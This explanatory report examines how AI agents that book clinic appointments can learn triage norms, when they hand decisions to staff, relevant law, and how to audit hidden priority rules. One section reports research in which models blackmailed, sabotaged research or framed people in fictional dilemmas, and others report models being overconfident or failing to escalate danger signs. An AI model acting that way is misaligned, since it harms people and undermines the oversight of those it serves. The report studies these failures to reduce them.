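An agent also can't learn about anything the simulation leaves out. In Amalina and An's double-booking program, a random draw determines whether each simulated patient attends, and the reward depends on the result. If C's chance of attending is fixed at 70%, an agent can learn to double-book C, but it can't learn that a call from an interpreter might help C attend. The developers would have to add the call as an action and estimate its effect using data from real patients.

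### Training on reasons as well as examples

The best recent evidence on adding reasons to training examples comes from a problem very different from triage. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's model Claude could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of tests.

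The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when they used new examples in which the AI also discussed its values and explained its choice. To produce these examples, they added instructions about honesty, rules and human authority to the prompt, then removed the instructions before training. A clinic's supplier could try the same with a triage policy, so that the model follows it without having to read it each time.

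In a third set of examples, a person had the dilemma and the AI gave advice. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice did as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model misbehaved in 19% of tests.

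A training example for a scheduling agent might include the reasons for a decision, such as that C goes before A because both are P2 and C has waited 15 days longer. It might also explain that C's missed visits are a reason to arrange an interpreter but not to move C down. In another example, a new booker might ask for advice on whether to give the slot to A, who is more likely to turn up. An agent trained on such examples might handle an unfamiliar case better than one that had seen only the final order of patients.

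There are good reasons to doubt that an agent taught the norms of triage would cope with every case. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas close to the test could nearly eliminate blackmail without fixing misbehaviour in less familiar situations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well with one trained on as many about AIs behaving badly. The first did better on questions that resembled the documents. In realistic chats the two mostly scored alike, and when acting as agents neither differed clearly from a model without this training. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic increasingly needs to study what happens inside its models, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

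None of this research tested scheduling. It is also easier to state a norm against blackmail than to state how many days of waiting should outweigh one level of urgency. If the clinic hasn't settled that number, a model can learn to give fluent reasons for putting either patient first.

### Whose norms the agent should learn

Clinicians, patients and managers may disagree about the right order, and the result can depend on how a developer combines their answers. Suppose each group votes on whether C or D gets the Thursday appointment, with these invented results.

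| Group | Choose C | Choose D |
|---|---|---|
| 20 clinicians | 18 | 2 |
| 100 patients | 40 | 60 |
| 5 managers | 3 | 2 |
| Everyone | 61 | 64 |

D wins narrowly if every person's vote counts equally, but C wins with an average of 63% if each group counts equally. Neither method is neutral, and a developer who pools all the answers in one file has chosen to count each person equally, perhaps without noticing.

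Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's answers into one set of scores, but this can let a small majority win every time. If 51% of people prefer patients like D, a rule that always follows the higher score gives D every contested slot, and the other 49% have no influence. Leaving the weights to a committee isn't necessarily better. According to *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a committee sets the US national exchange's priorities through an opaque and ad hoc process.

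It makes more sense to ask each group about what it knows. Clinicians can judge how much harm a delay would do. Patients can report what waiting is like and which appointment offers they can realistically accept. Managers know how many slots there will be. None of this settles how to weigh one patient's wait against another's. Freedman and colleagues note that medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for deciding how much it should matter whether a patient has young children.

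A body that patients can hold to account, with members from all three groups, should make that decision and publish the weights along with any disagreement. It should also decide which facts may count before anyone compares patients. Popularity isn't a safe test of which facts should count. In Freedman and colleagues' first survey, nine people suggested that a patient's criminal record should count and four suggested that it shouldn't.

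### Cases that separate urgency from its proxies

Even when everyone agrees on a norm, an agent can learn something else that happens to fit the examples. Suppose that in every training pair the more urgent patient also speaks English and the less urgent one needs an interpreter. Let *u* be the weight the model gives to urgency and *l* the weight it gives to speaking English. The odds of choosing the urgent patient depend only on the sum:

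ln[P/(1 − P)] = *u* + *l*

A model with *u* = 2 and *l* = 0 chooses the urgent patient 88% of the time. So does a model with *u* = 0.5 and *l* = 1.5, because the odds depend on *u* + *l*, so we can't distinguish the two models by collecting more pairs like this. If the urgent patient is the one who needs the interpreter, the odds depend on *u* − *l* instead. The first model still chooses the urgent patient 88% of the time, but the second only 27%.

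The training cases should therefore mix the facts. Freedman and colleagues used every combination of their three facts, and Keswani and colleagues drew most of their patients' features independently at random so that those features weren't correlated. A clinic could combine each level of urgency with different languages, postcodes, attendance records and ways of contacting the clinic. It should also vary the referral letters. If urgent patients in the records tend to have long letters from confident doctors, some training cases should describe a dangerous symptom in two plain lines, and others a mild complaint in two pages marked "urgent".

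Random mixing can produce patients who couldn't exist, so a clinician should check the cases. The same fact can be medically relevant in one case and a proxy in another. Age may change how dangerous a symptom is, but it shouldn't move a patient up because the model associates youth with deserving care. For each case, the clinician should write down which facts justify the order, and those notes can serve as the reasons in the training examples.

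### Held-out cases

To test whether an agent has learned the norm, the clinic needs cases the developer never used in training. New patients described in the same format aren't enough, because a model could handle those with a shortcut. The following cases are harder to pass with a shortcut.

| Held-out case | Answer under the norm | Likely cause of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A type of clinic absent from training | Same principles, new conditions | The agent memorised which diagnoses go first |
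| Two P2 patients with equal waits, one of whom has missed visits | Neither has priority | The agent treats attendance as merit |
| The clinic changes how many days of waiting equal one step in urgency | The order changes to match | The agent learned the old order, not the rule |
| A manager writes that Thursday's slot must not go unused | C still comes first, with help to attend | The agent puts filling the slot above need |
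| A patient mentions a new symptom while changing a date | The agent reports it to a nurse | The agent learned the norm only for ranking questions |

The last two cases should run through the whole booking process, with messages to answer and functions to call. Kutasov and colleagues traced much of Claude's misbehaviour to safety training that was almost entirely chat, which hadn't prepared the model for situations where it could act. An agent that ranks A and C correctly when asked might still offer the slot to A because A's message arrived first.

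The clinic should keep these test cases from the developer and write new ones after any failure that leads to more training. Otherwise the agent may improve on the test without improving elsewhere. The clinic also needs many cases. An agent that makes no mistakes in 60 independent cases could still have a true error rate of about 5%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a mistake.

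The held-out cases should include some on which clinicians disagree. If 11 of 20 clinicians choose patient C and nine choose patient A, marking A as wrong would reward the agent for false certainty. A better test is whether the agent treats the choice as close and gives reasons the clinic accepts, whichever patient it favours.

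## When the agent should hand the decision to a person

Even a well-trained agent should leave some decisions to people. This is called deferral. It takes staff time and can delay an appointment offer, so a clinic has to choose which decisions are worth reviewing.

### What a review is worth

A review is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost:

(*e*ₐ − *e*ᵣ) × *H* > *c*

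Here *e*ₐ is the agent's error rate on this kind of decision, *e*ᵣ is the reviewer's error rate, *H* is the harm a mistake would cause, and *c* is the burden of the review, including any delay. If the reviewer makes mistakes as often as the agent, the review has no expected benefit, however serious the decision.

Suppose an agent makes 300 decisions a day and staff can review 20 of them. These figures are invented, and harm is measured in arbitrary points.

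| Decision | Number a day | Agent's error rate | Reviewer's error rate | Harm per mistake | Harm prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the time of a routine visit | 200 | 1% | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| Offer a slot to a clear first choice | 60 | 4% | 3% | 5 | 0.05 |
| Choose between two almost equal claims | 20 | 40% | 35% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Respond to a possible new symptom | 12 | 10% | 4% | 100 | 6 |
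| Move a booked patient | 8 | 15% | 10% | 20 | 1 |

Without reviews, the expected harm is 166 points a day. If staff review all the possible symptoms and all the moves, they prevent 80 points. If they instead review the 20 decisions the agent is least sure about, they prevent one point, because those decisions are between patients with almost equal claims. This would happen even if the agent knew its error rates exactly, since confidence doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do or whether a person would decide better.

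Models also misjudge their own accuracy. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses a simpler version of the rule in which the reviewer is always right. An agent should then defer when its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*H*, which is 75% if a mistake is four times as bad as a review. The paper tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. The accuracy at which a model deferred half the time varied from about 55% for some models to above 90% for others. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

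Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, decided correctly whether to defer 62% of the time. Telling it that a mistake was four times as bad as a review raised this only to 64%, and also letting it reason at length raised it to 79%. After fine-tuning, the model applied the rule almost perfectly when the researchers told it how accurate a prediction was likely to be. When they didn't, it made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. A clinic therefore has to measure the agent's error rate for each kind of decision and give the agent those rates.

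Results from health care are similar. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that five small models stated an average confidence of 83–95%, with little difference between right and wrong decisions. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), more than 60% of a diagnostic agent's confidence scores were either 0.95 or 1.0. A hospital couldn't have used those scores to pick out the less certain half of cases for review.

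Qiu and colleagues got better results by asking the same model whether the clinical evidence was enough for a diagnosis, without showing it the agent's diagnosis or reasoning. Among 551 acute cases, the half that scored highest on this question contained only three of the agent's 88 wrong diagnoses. But the method doesn't work everywhere. In a set of cases from many specialties, the agent was right less than half the time, and the researchers' safety check sent every case to a clinician. A scheduling agent could use a similar question to find referrals with too little information to support their urgency category.

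### Learning when to defer

Software can also learn from past cases which decisions to leave to people. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together: a classifier that gives answers, and a rejector that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. If all mistakes are equally bad and reviews cost nothing, the best policy is to defer when

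max_y P(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≤ P(*M* = *Y* | *x*)

Here *x* is the information the model has, *Y* is the right answer and *M* is the expert's answer. The left side is the classifier's best chance of being right, and the right side is the expert's chance. The expert may also have information the model lacks, such as how breathless a patient sounds on the phone. In training, "defer" is one more possible answer, and the model gets credit for choosing it when the expert was right.

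Training a classifier together with a rejector, the function that decides which cases go to an expert, helps when the classifier is too simple to handle every case well. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the expert is always right about the larger of two groups. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on both, and comparing its confidence with the expert's afterwards can't fix that. When it is trained with a rejector, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

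Learning to defer needs past cases with both the expert's answer and the right answer. A clinic may know which patients got worse while they waited, but it has no record of who should have had Thursday's slot. The method is therefore better suited to predicting patients' health than to choosing between B and C.

Once the agent is in use, the clinic learns mainly from the cases the agent defers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can look reliable after a few lucky answers, stop deferring similar cases, and never get the feedback that would correct the mistake. The paper's method assumes the agent is less accurate than it looks until experts have checked enough cases. A clinic could also keep one or two of its 20 daily reviews for decisions chosen at random.

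Saketos and colleagues also show that an agent should defer less when reviewers have a backlog, because each new case delays the others. Deferring less makes sense for minor decisions, but on a busy Monday it could leave a patient's new chest pain unreviewed. The agent should refer any case with danger signs to a nurse, however long the queue is.

Deferral can also be unfair to patients whose cases are unusual. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports that three methods deferred about 10% of chest X-rays overall but 38–48% of those in the rarer class. Research cited in *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) found that deferral can harm patients with under-represented conditions if the model's confidence is less reliable for them, even when it looks reliable on average. If few patients in the training data needed interpreters, an agent might be more likely to send C's case for review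 than A's. C could then lose the Thursday slot while waiting for a reviewer, so the clinic should hold the slot during the review.

### Decisions that should go to a person

A clinic can list in advance some situations that the agent must hand over.

| Situation | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New or worsening symptoms | A nurse, at once if there are danger signs | A missed symptom can cause serious harm |
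| A possible change of urgency category | A clinician | It is a medical judgement and affects everyone else's place |
| Moving a booked patient to a later date | Booking staff, or a clinician if the patient would pass the target wait or has been moved before | The patient has relied on the date and may get worse |
| A close choice between different kinds of claim | The people who set the policy | There may be no agreed right answer |
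| Missing information | Booking staff, if the agent can't get it by asking | A wrong guess could cost the patient a place |
| A request for a person, or an appeal | A named member of staff | The patient may know that the record is wrong |

If two P2 patients have waited equally long, ordinary code can choose between them at random. Choosing between B and C is different because it depends on how the clinic weighs waiting time against urgency. If bookers settle such cases themselves, the outcome may depend on who is on duty. The agent should follow the published rule on Thursday and record the case, so that the people responsible for the policy can review similar cases together and change the rule if necessary.

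When information is missing, the agent should usually ask for it before handing the decision to a person. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a model sometimes gave conditional answers, such as recommending the emergency department if blood pressure was above 180/120 but a same-day clinic if it was 140–180. Such an answer shows which fact is missing, and the patient or a nurse may be able to supply it. If a referral has no urgency category, though, a clinician must assign one.

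Ordinary code can detect a blank category, two close scores or an attempt to move a booking. Recognising a symptom in a patient's message is harder. Zheng and colleagues tested five models on this with 400 invented healthcare episodes. Even when instructed to watch for problems, the models missed 32–97% of the cases that the researchers thought should go to a person. The best model made an acceptable decision in 97% of cases when the information was complete, but in only 78% when sources conflicted. Models often mentioned the danger sign in their explanation but did too little about it. One model asked a clarifying question in 70% of the cases it should have handed to a person.

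Keyword rules for danger signs, contradictions and missing facts reduced the share of missed cases to 12–24%. But when the researchers reworded 30 phrases that the rules had caught, the rules missed all 30. One rule also wrongly flagged "pharmacy, lot number" as a numb arm. A clinic could run keyword rules alongside a stronger model, but it should test both on the words patients use, including in translation.

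Each handover also needs a deadline, or Thursday's slot may go unused while the case sits in someone's inbox. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) discusses ranking systems that fall back on a default order when they are unsure. The agent could also use a default order if nobody has settled a close choice by noon on Wednesday. It should not use one when there is a possible danger sign. If the first clinician doesn't respond to that alert, the agent should send it to another.

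### Flagging patients up but never down

A clinic might let its agent flag a patient as more urgent but never as less urgent, because an unnecessary call from a nurse usually does much less harm than a missed deterioration. Moving one patient up still moves others down, even if their own categories stay the same. The rule also doesn't prevent bias, since a model that underrates how urgent women's cases are, as DeepSeek V3.1 did, could still disadvantage women by failing to flag them.

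An agent that flags too many patients can also leave more of those who are getting worse undetected. Suppose, using invented figures, that six patients are getting worse and a nurse can review 12 randomly chosen flags a day.

| | Cautious agent | Selective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 60 | 15 |
| Flagged patients who are getting worse | 6 | 5 |
| Share of flags the nurse can review | 20% | 80% |
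| Worsening patients the nurse finds, on average | 1.2 | 4 |

The cautious agent misses nobody, but the nurse finds fewer than a third as many of the patients who need help. The agent should therefore put flags for the patients in most danger first, and the clinic should judge it by how many worsening patients get help in time.

Upgrades also accumulate if nobody moves down. If clinicians upgraded 10% of the remaining P3 patients each month, 47% of those still waiting after six months would have become P2. P2 status would then be a weaker guide to who needs care first, and P2 patients could wait longer, as in Gupta and colleagues' simulation.

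The agent should not be able to lower a patient's category itself, because if it does so wrongly, the patient may never find out. But it could ask a clinician to check a category that looks too high, and the clinician could then lower it after speaking to the patient.

### Whether people make better decisions

The case for deferral depends on the reviewer making fewer mistakes than the agent. That is less likely if staff have too much to check. Qiu and colleagues describe how compulsory checks cause alert fatigue, in which busy clinicians dismiss or override warnings out of habit.

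People may also trust the software too much, a tendency called automation bias. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues in which biased or overconfident AI output made clinicians less accurate, even after they had been trained to use AI.

Showing a nurse the agent's answer first can remove much of the benefit of a review. In the example above, the agent is wrong about 10% of possible symptoms, and a nurse working alone is wrong about 4%. Suppose a nurse who sees the agent's answer first accepts half of its mistakes and wrongly changes 1% of its correct answers. The nurse's error rate is then 5.9% (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.01), and the 12 daily symptom reviews prevent 49 points of harm instead of 72. The clinic could ask the nurse to record a judgement before seeing the agent's. This takes longer, but it's probably worth it when a mistake could be dangerous.

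The mix of cases a reviewer sees also matters. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into two types. People who saw mostly one type made more mistakes on that type than people who saw a balanced mix, possibly because they expected a more even mix. The participants weren't clinicians, but a nurse who sees only genuine emergencies might start to doubt some of them. Reviewing some randomly chosen ordinary cases might help prevent this and also help the nurse check the agent.

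Reviewers may also be inconsistent, as members of the public were in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study. A clinic can check its own staff by giving two reviewers the same cases separately. If each case has only one right answer and they disagree on 20% of cases, at least one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 10%. The rate could be higher, because they may also agree on a wrong answer.

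Staff overrides can correct a bad order, as they sometimes did in Auckland, but they can also bring back the biases that a rule was meant to remove. For example, a booker might give C's slot to A because A is easier to reach. Staff should have to record a reason for each override so that the clinic can later check whether some groups lose out more often.

The clinic should still leave some decisions to people, because a nurse can talk to a patient and notice things the agent would miss. But it should test its reviewers as well as its agent, and shouldn't count a quick click on "approve" as a review.

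### What the law requires

Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains that Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, largely prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Changing the time of a routine visit probably isn't significant, but deciding who sees a specialist months sooner might be.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Clinics benefit less than most organisations because, unless certain conditions are met, the restriction still applies to significant decisions based even partly on special category data, according to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025*. Special category data includes health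 data, such as a patient's urgency category.

Organisations must also tell people about such decisions, let them contest the result, and give them access to human intervention, according to CMS's *UK data protection*. The UK's data regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* says later regulations may define what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. If a clerk approves hundreds of bookings without reading them, the organisation would have a weak basis for claiming that people make the decisions.

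The US federal rule *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) prohibits covered health organisations from using patient care decision support tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. These organisations must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. DLA Piper (2024) reports that the regulator reads the rule broadly enough to include "allocation of resources".

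Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the rule applies to tools that support clinical decisions, including paper triage flowcharts. It therefore applies more clearly to software that assigns urgency categories than to software that only books times. Purely administrative scheduling may fall outside this section, but the general ban on discrimination still applies. The regulation also has a section on meaningful access for people with limited English, which matters for C.

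The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for uses it classifies as high-risk, but it is uncertain whether outpatient booking is one of them. One of the two relevant categories in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is emergency services, which includes software that prioritises patients in emergency departments. Under the draft, scheduling medical appointments falls outside this category because it doesn't involve life-threatening emergencies.

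The other category covers public authorities' decisions on access to essential services, including health care. The draft's examples include software that decides who gets priority for scarce home-care hours. An agent that ranks patients for a public hospital's scarce appointments looks similar to that software, though the draft has no example of outpatient waiting lists. It is easier to argue that an agent that only changes appointment times falls outside the category.

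Human approval alone would not take an agent out of the high-risk class. The draft also treats an agent's connected parts as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a supplier couldn't avoid the rules by separating the ranking from the conversation. Parts that only do narrow procedural work, such as translating applications, may be exempt.

Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the guidelines are not binding and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The EU has postponed the main duties for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. A public hospital in the EU that buys a ranking agent now should ask the supplier how it has classified the agent and who will pay for changes if regulators disagree.

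## Finding hidden priority rules in booking records and with test patients

A clinic can publish a fair rule for its waiting list and still see patients in a different order. A hidden priority rule is any factor outside the declared policy that changes who comes first, whether or not anyone intended it. If C keeps losing slots to English speakers, the clinic should find out whether this is chance and, if not, what is causing it. It can search its booking records for a pattern, or send the agent invented patients who differ in only one respect.

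### Where hidden rules come from

The same pattern can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Origin | How it could hold C back | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy in the data | The score treats frequent past visits as a sign of need, and C has had few because of the language barrier | Measure need more directly |
| A software setting | Offers go out only through the portal | Change the setting and test the change |
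| A learned habit | The agent copies bookers who found English speakers easier to phone | Retrain the agent, or rank patients in ordinary code |
| Deliberate insertion | A manager tells the agent to avoid interpreter visits on busy days | Delete the instruction and require approval for new ones |

The best-known proxy is the cost of care. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients it picked automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the developer on a version that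 predicted health as well as cost, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score.

In December 2020, Stanford's hospital used a formula to rank staff for its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. ProPublica reported that only seven of more than 1,300 resident doctors made the list, although many of them treated COVID-19 patients. The formula used age and place of work, among other things. Residents are mostly young, and they rotate between departments, so they had no fixed location to enter. After they protested, Stanford apologised and changed its plan so that they would be vaccinated sooner. Nobody seems to have decided to put residents last, and a count of the list by job title would have exposed the problem before the hospital sent any invitations.

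If an agent has learned to favour some patients, no setting will show it. A priority rule that someone added deliberately can be just as hard to see, because it takes only one sentence in the agent's instructions. For example, a supplier paid for each completed booking would have a reason to favour patients who accept quickly.

### How the UK's liver score held back younger patients

Since March 2018, a national scheme in the UK has offered many donor livers to named patients in order of their Transplant Benefit Score. The score is the time a patient would be expected to live with the new liver minus the time expected without it. Younger patients should score well because they have more years to gain. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain that younger patients scored badly because the software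 counts survival only up to five years. Longer follow-up data weren't readily available when its developers built it.

Data from a Scottish transplant unit show the effect of the cap. Without a transplant, the software predicted a median survival of 263 days for patients aged 60 or over and 861 days for patients aged 25 to 49, although the two groups had equally severe liver disease. With a transplant, it predicted about 1,600 days for both groups, close to the five-year maximum of 1,826. The median score was therefore 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger one. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

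The developers listed age as an input but never declared a policy of putting older patients first. A patient group had warned about the cap in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Narayanan and colleagues recount how Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, used a web calculator built by a surgeon's team to discover the problem. She also found that doctors could not override the score and that patients could not appeal. Follow-up studies found, however, that the scheme saved more lives than the system it replaced.

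The score also disadvantaged patients with liver cancer. It used separate statistical models for patients with and without cancer, and changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer" could raise their predicted survival without a transplant. Reading either model alone would not reveal this. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) reported that the scheme's monitoring committee had raised a concern about the number of offers to these patients. Its follow-up, *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), found that cancer patients made up 21% of the waiting list but received 12% of the transplants.

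The same paper simulated several corrections, and the recommended one raised cancer patients' share of transplants to 15%. But cancer patients tend to be older, so the share going to people aged 17 to 49 fell from 28% to 24%, although that age group made up 31% of the list. A clinic that corrects one hidden rule should therefore recheck every group before adopting the change.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score in October 2022. PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease, reports in its response *NLOS* that a later review recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted factor, let patients appeal, and provide a calculator for priority scores. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient charities also asked for more weight on the years of life gained after the first five. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin*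 that the review was complete and that implementation work would follow.

A software change also introduced a hidden rule into the liver scheme. When staff updated the kidney and pancreas schemes in September 2019, "an unexpected and untested change" reached the liver scheme at the same time, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. It altered how many patients appeared as named candidates, and staff removed it after eight days. The same could happen at a clinic if a supplier's update to the reminder software also changes who gets offers.

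### Fitting a model to the booking log

To look for hidden rules in its own records, a clinic needs to know who could have had each freed slot as well as who got it. It can then estimate how much each fact about a patient affected the choice. Let **x**ᵢ be the list of facts about patient *i*, such as urgency and days waited, and let **β** be the weight on each fact. A standard choice model gives the chance that patient *i* gets the first offer as

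P(*i*) = exp(**β**·**x**ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(**β**·**x**ⱼ)

where the sum covers everyone eligible for that slot. With only two patients, this is the Bradley–Terry model again, with exp(**β**·**x**) as each patient's score. The auditor looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, using only the declared criteria at first. The auditor then adds undeclared attributes, such as language or postcode, one at a time. If an added attribute gets a weight clearly different from zero, it helps predict who gets the offer even after urgency and waiting time.

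Suppose, with invented figures, that the log contains 100 slots for which two patients tied on urgency and waiting time, and only one of them needed an interpreter. The agent offered the slot first to the patient who needed an interpreter 35 times. The declared factors cancel out because the patients tied on them, so the estimated weight on needing an interpreter is ln(35/65), or −0.62. The 95% confidence interval is −1.03 to −0.21, which excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

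An auditor would normally fit one model to all the slots, including those without a tie. Suppose this gives weights of 2 for each step in urgency, 0.02 for each day waited and −0.62 for needing an interpreter. The table shows each patient's chance of getting the first offer for Thursday's slot.

| Patient | Declared criteria only | With the interpreter weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 33% |
| B | 18% | 22% |
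| C | 37% | 24% |
| D | 18% | 22% |

The weight can also be converted into days of waiting. Since 0.62/0.02 is 31, needing an interpreter lowers C's priority as much as having waited 31 fewer days, which a manager can understand without knowing any statistics.

If the auditor's model misstates the declared rule, an attribute that played no part in the clinic's decisions can appear to matter. For example, if the clinic uses strict priority but the model adds urgency and waiting time together, the model will mispredict many choices, and those errors may show up as an effect of language. The auditor should enter the declared rule in its exact form, for example as each patient's place in the published order. An auditor who tests 20 attributes that have no effect at the usual 5% level should also expect about one false alarm, so it's best to list the important attributes in advance and check any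 surprising result on new data.

If ordinary code ranks the patients, the auditor can check that step without a choice model by rerunning the published rule on the recorded facts and looking at every slot where the result differs from the actual booking.

Neither method will find a rule that is applied before patients are ranked. If the clinic drops C because C has no portal account, C never appears among the eligible patients, so the choice model can't detect the rule. The auditor should also compare how often the eligibility check excludes each group, and why.

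### Counting overtakings and checking overrides

A simpler check, which needs no statistical model, is to count overtakings. If Thursday's slot goes to C, nobody is overtaken. Giving it to A overtakes one patient, to B two, and to D three. C is overtaken in every case except the first, so the clinic should count overtakings for each patient as well as the total.

Some overtaking is legitimate. The accumulating priority rule intentionally puts B ahead of A and C, and it is not unfair for another patient to get a slot that someone declined. The clinic should exclude cases of overtaking that its own rule would produce and sort the rest by reason. The table below uses invented data for 400 slots, each with one patient first in line under the published rule.

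| | Needs an interpreter | Doesn't need one |
|---|---|---|
| Times first in line | 40 | 360 |
| Overtaken | 14 | 54 |
| Because they declined | 3 | 40 |
| Because they didn't reply | 8 | 9 |
| Because staff overrode the order | 1 | 3 |
| No reason recorded | 2 | 2 |

Patients who needed interpreters were overtaken 35% of the time, compared with 15% for other patients. Most of the difference comes from unanswered offers, which suggests that the clinic should check the language and timing of its messages before it blames the ranking. Someone should also read all four cases without a reason.

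For each override, the auditor should compare the patient who lost the slot with the patient who received it. If bookers often write "hard to reach" and the patients who lose slots mostly need interpreters, the clinic has found both a habit of passing over patients and the reason for it. Some overrides are not recorded as overrides. A booker can mark C as unavailable, let the agent offer the slot to A, and then change C's record back, so the auditor should also look for short-lived changes to a patient's status.

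Overrides can also show that the declared rule is wrong. If several nurses keep moving up patients with the same symptom, the clinic should ask clinicians whether those patients belong in a more urgent category.

### When the urgency category is biased

The main weakness of a log audit is that it assumes the declared criteria are correct. For example, DeepSeek V3.1 tends to rate women as less urgent, so it might put some women in P3 who should be in P2. An agent that followed the rule perfectly would then make those women wait too long, but the choice model would still give gender a weight of zero.

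The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed such an audit, because patients with the same risk score got the same treatment whatever their race. The bias was in the score itself. The researchers found it because they also had an independent measure of health, the number of chronic illnesses each patient had.

A clinic can check its priority categories independently by asking two clinicians to regrade a random sample of referrals without seeing the original category or unnecessary personal details. If they would move 20% of women's P3 referrals up to P2 but only 10% of men's, the original categories are probably biased against women. The clinic can also check how many patients in each category turned out to have a serious condition, but these results can mislead because patients who waited longer may have become sicker while waiting. The new graders may also share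 the original graders' bias, particularly if the wording of the referral letter already reflects it.

Fitting the choice model twice, with and without the urgency category, also helps. The model without the category shows the whole gap between groups, including any part that reflects real medical need, while the model with it leaves out any bias in the category itself. A large difference between the two results is a reason for the auditor to examine how patients get their categories. The liver scheme's committee based its concern about cancer patients on the number of offers, without adjusting for the score.

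### The Berlin test of an online booking site

A paired test avoids part of this problem because the tester makes up the patients' details. The tester sends two requests that are identical except for one attribute and compares the answers. If both patients have the same illness, a difference in need can't explain why one gets an earlier date.

Kreuzenbeck and Angerer used this method on Doctolib, a large European booking site, in *How Online Scheduling Platforms Affect Insurance-Based Disparities in Access* (2026). Most Germans have statutory health insurance, and about 11% have private insurance, which generally pays doctors more. In January and February 2025, the researchers searched 1,867 Berlin listings as a new patient with each type of insurance. They recorded the first date on offer and stopped before booking, so they took no appointments from real patients. They analyzed the 492 listings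 that had a slot for both types of insurance.

| | Statutory insurance | Private insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 50.4 days | 22.6 days |
| Median wait | 37 days | 7 days |
| Listings offering this patient the earlier date | 37 | 283 |

The other 172 listings offered both patients the same date. The average gap was 27.8 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 23.6 to 31.9, and it was still 23.1 days after the researchers removed the longest waits. Children's doctors offered both patients the same dates, while at orthopaedic practices the patient with statutory insurance waited 25 days longer.

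The two profiles also differed in age and gender. The patient with statutory insurance was a 42-year-old man and the one with private insurance was a 36-year-old woman. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer therefore swapped the insurance types and repeated the search for the first 20 listings in each specialty. The earlier dates went with the same insurance type every time, which makes age or gender an unlikely explanation.

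The site's order of listings may add to the effect. In the four specialties where the researchers could reconstruct the order the private patient saw, practices that offered both patients the same date appeared on average 58 places, or almost three pages, below practices that saw private patients sooner. Sorting by earliest appointment would produce this gap without using insurance status. It could also reward practices for keeping early slots for private patients, but the researchers couldn't see the site's ranking formula, and the study doesn't prove that this happens.

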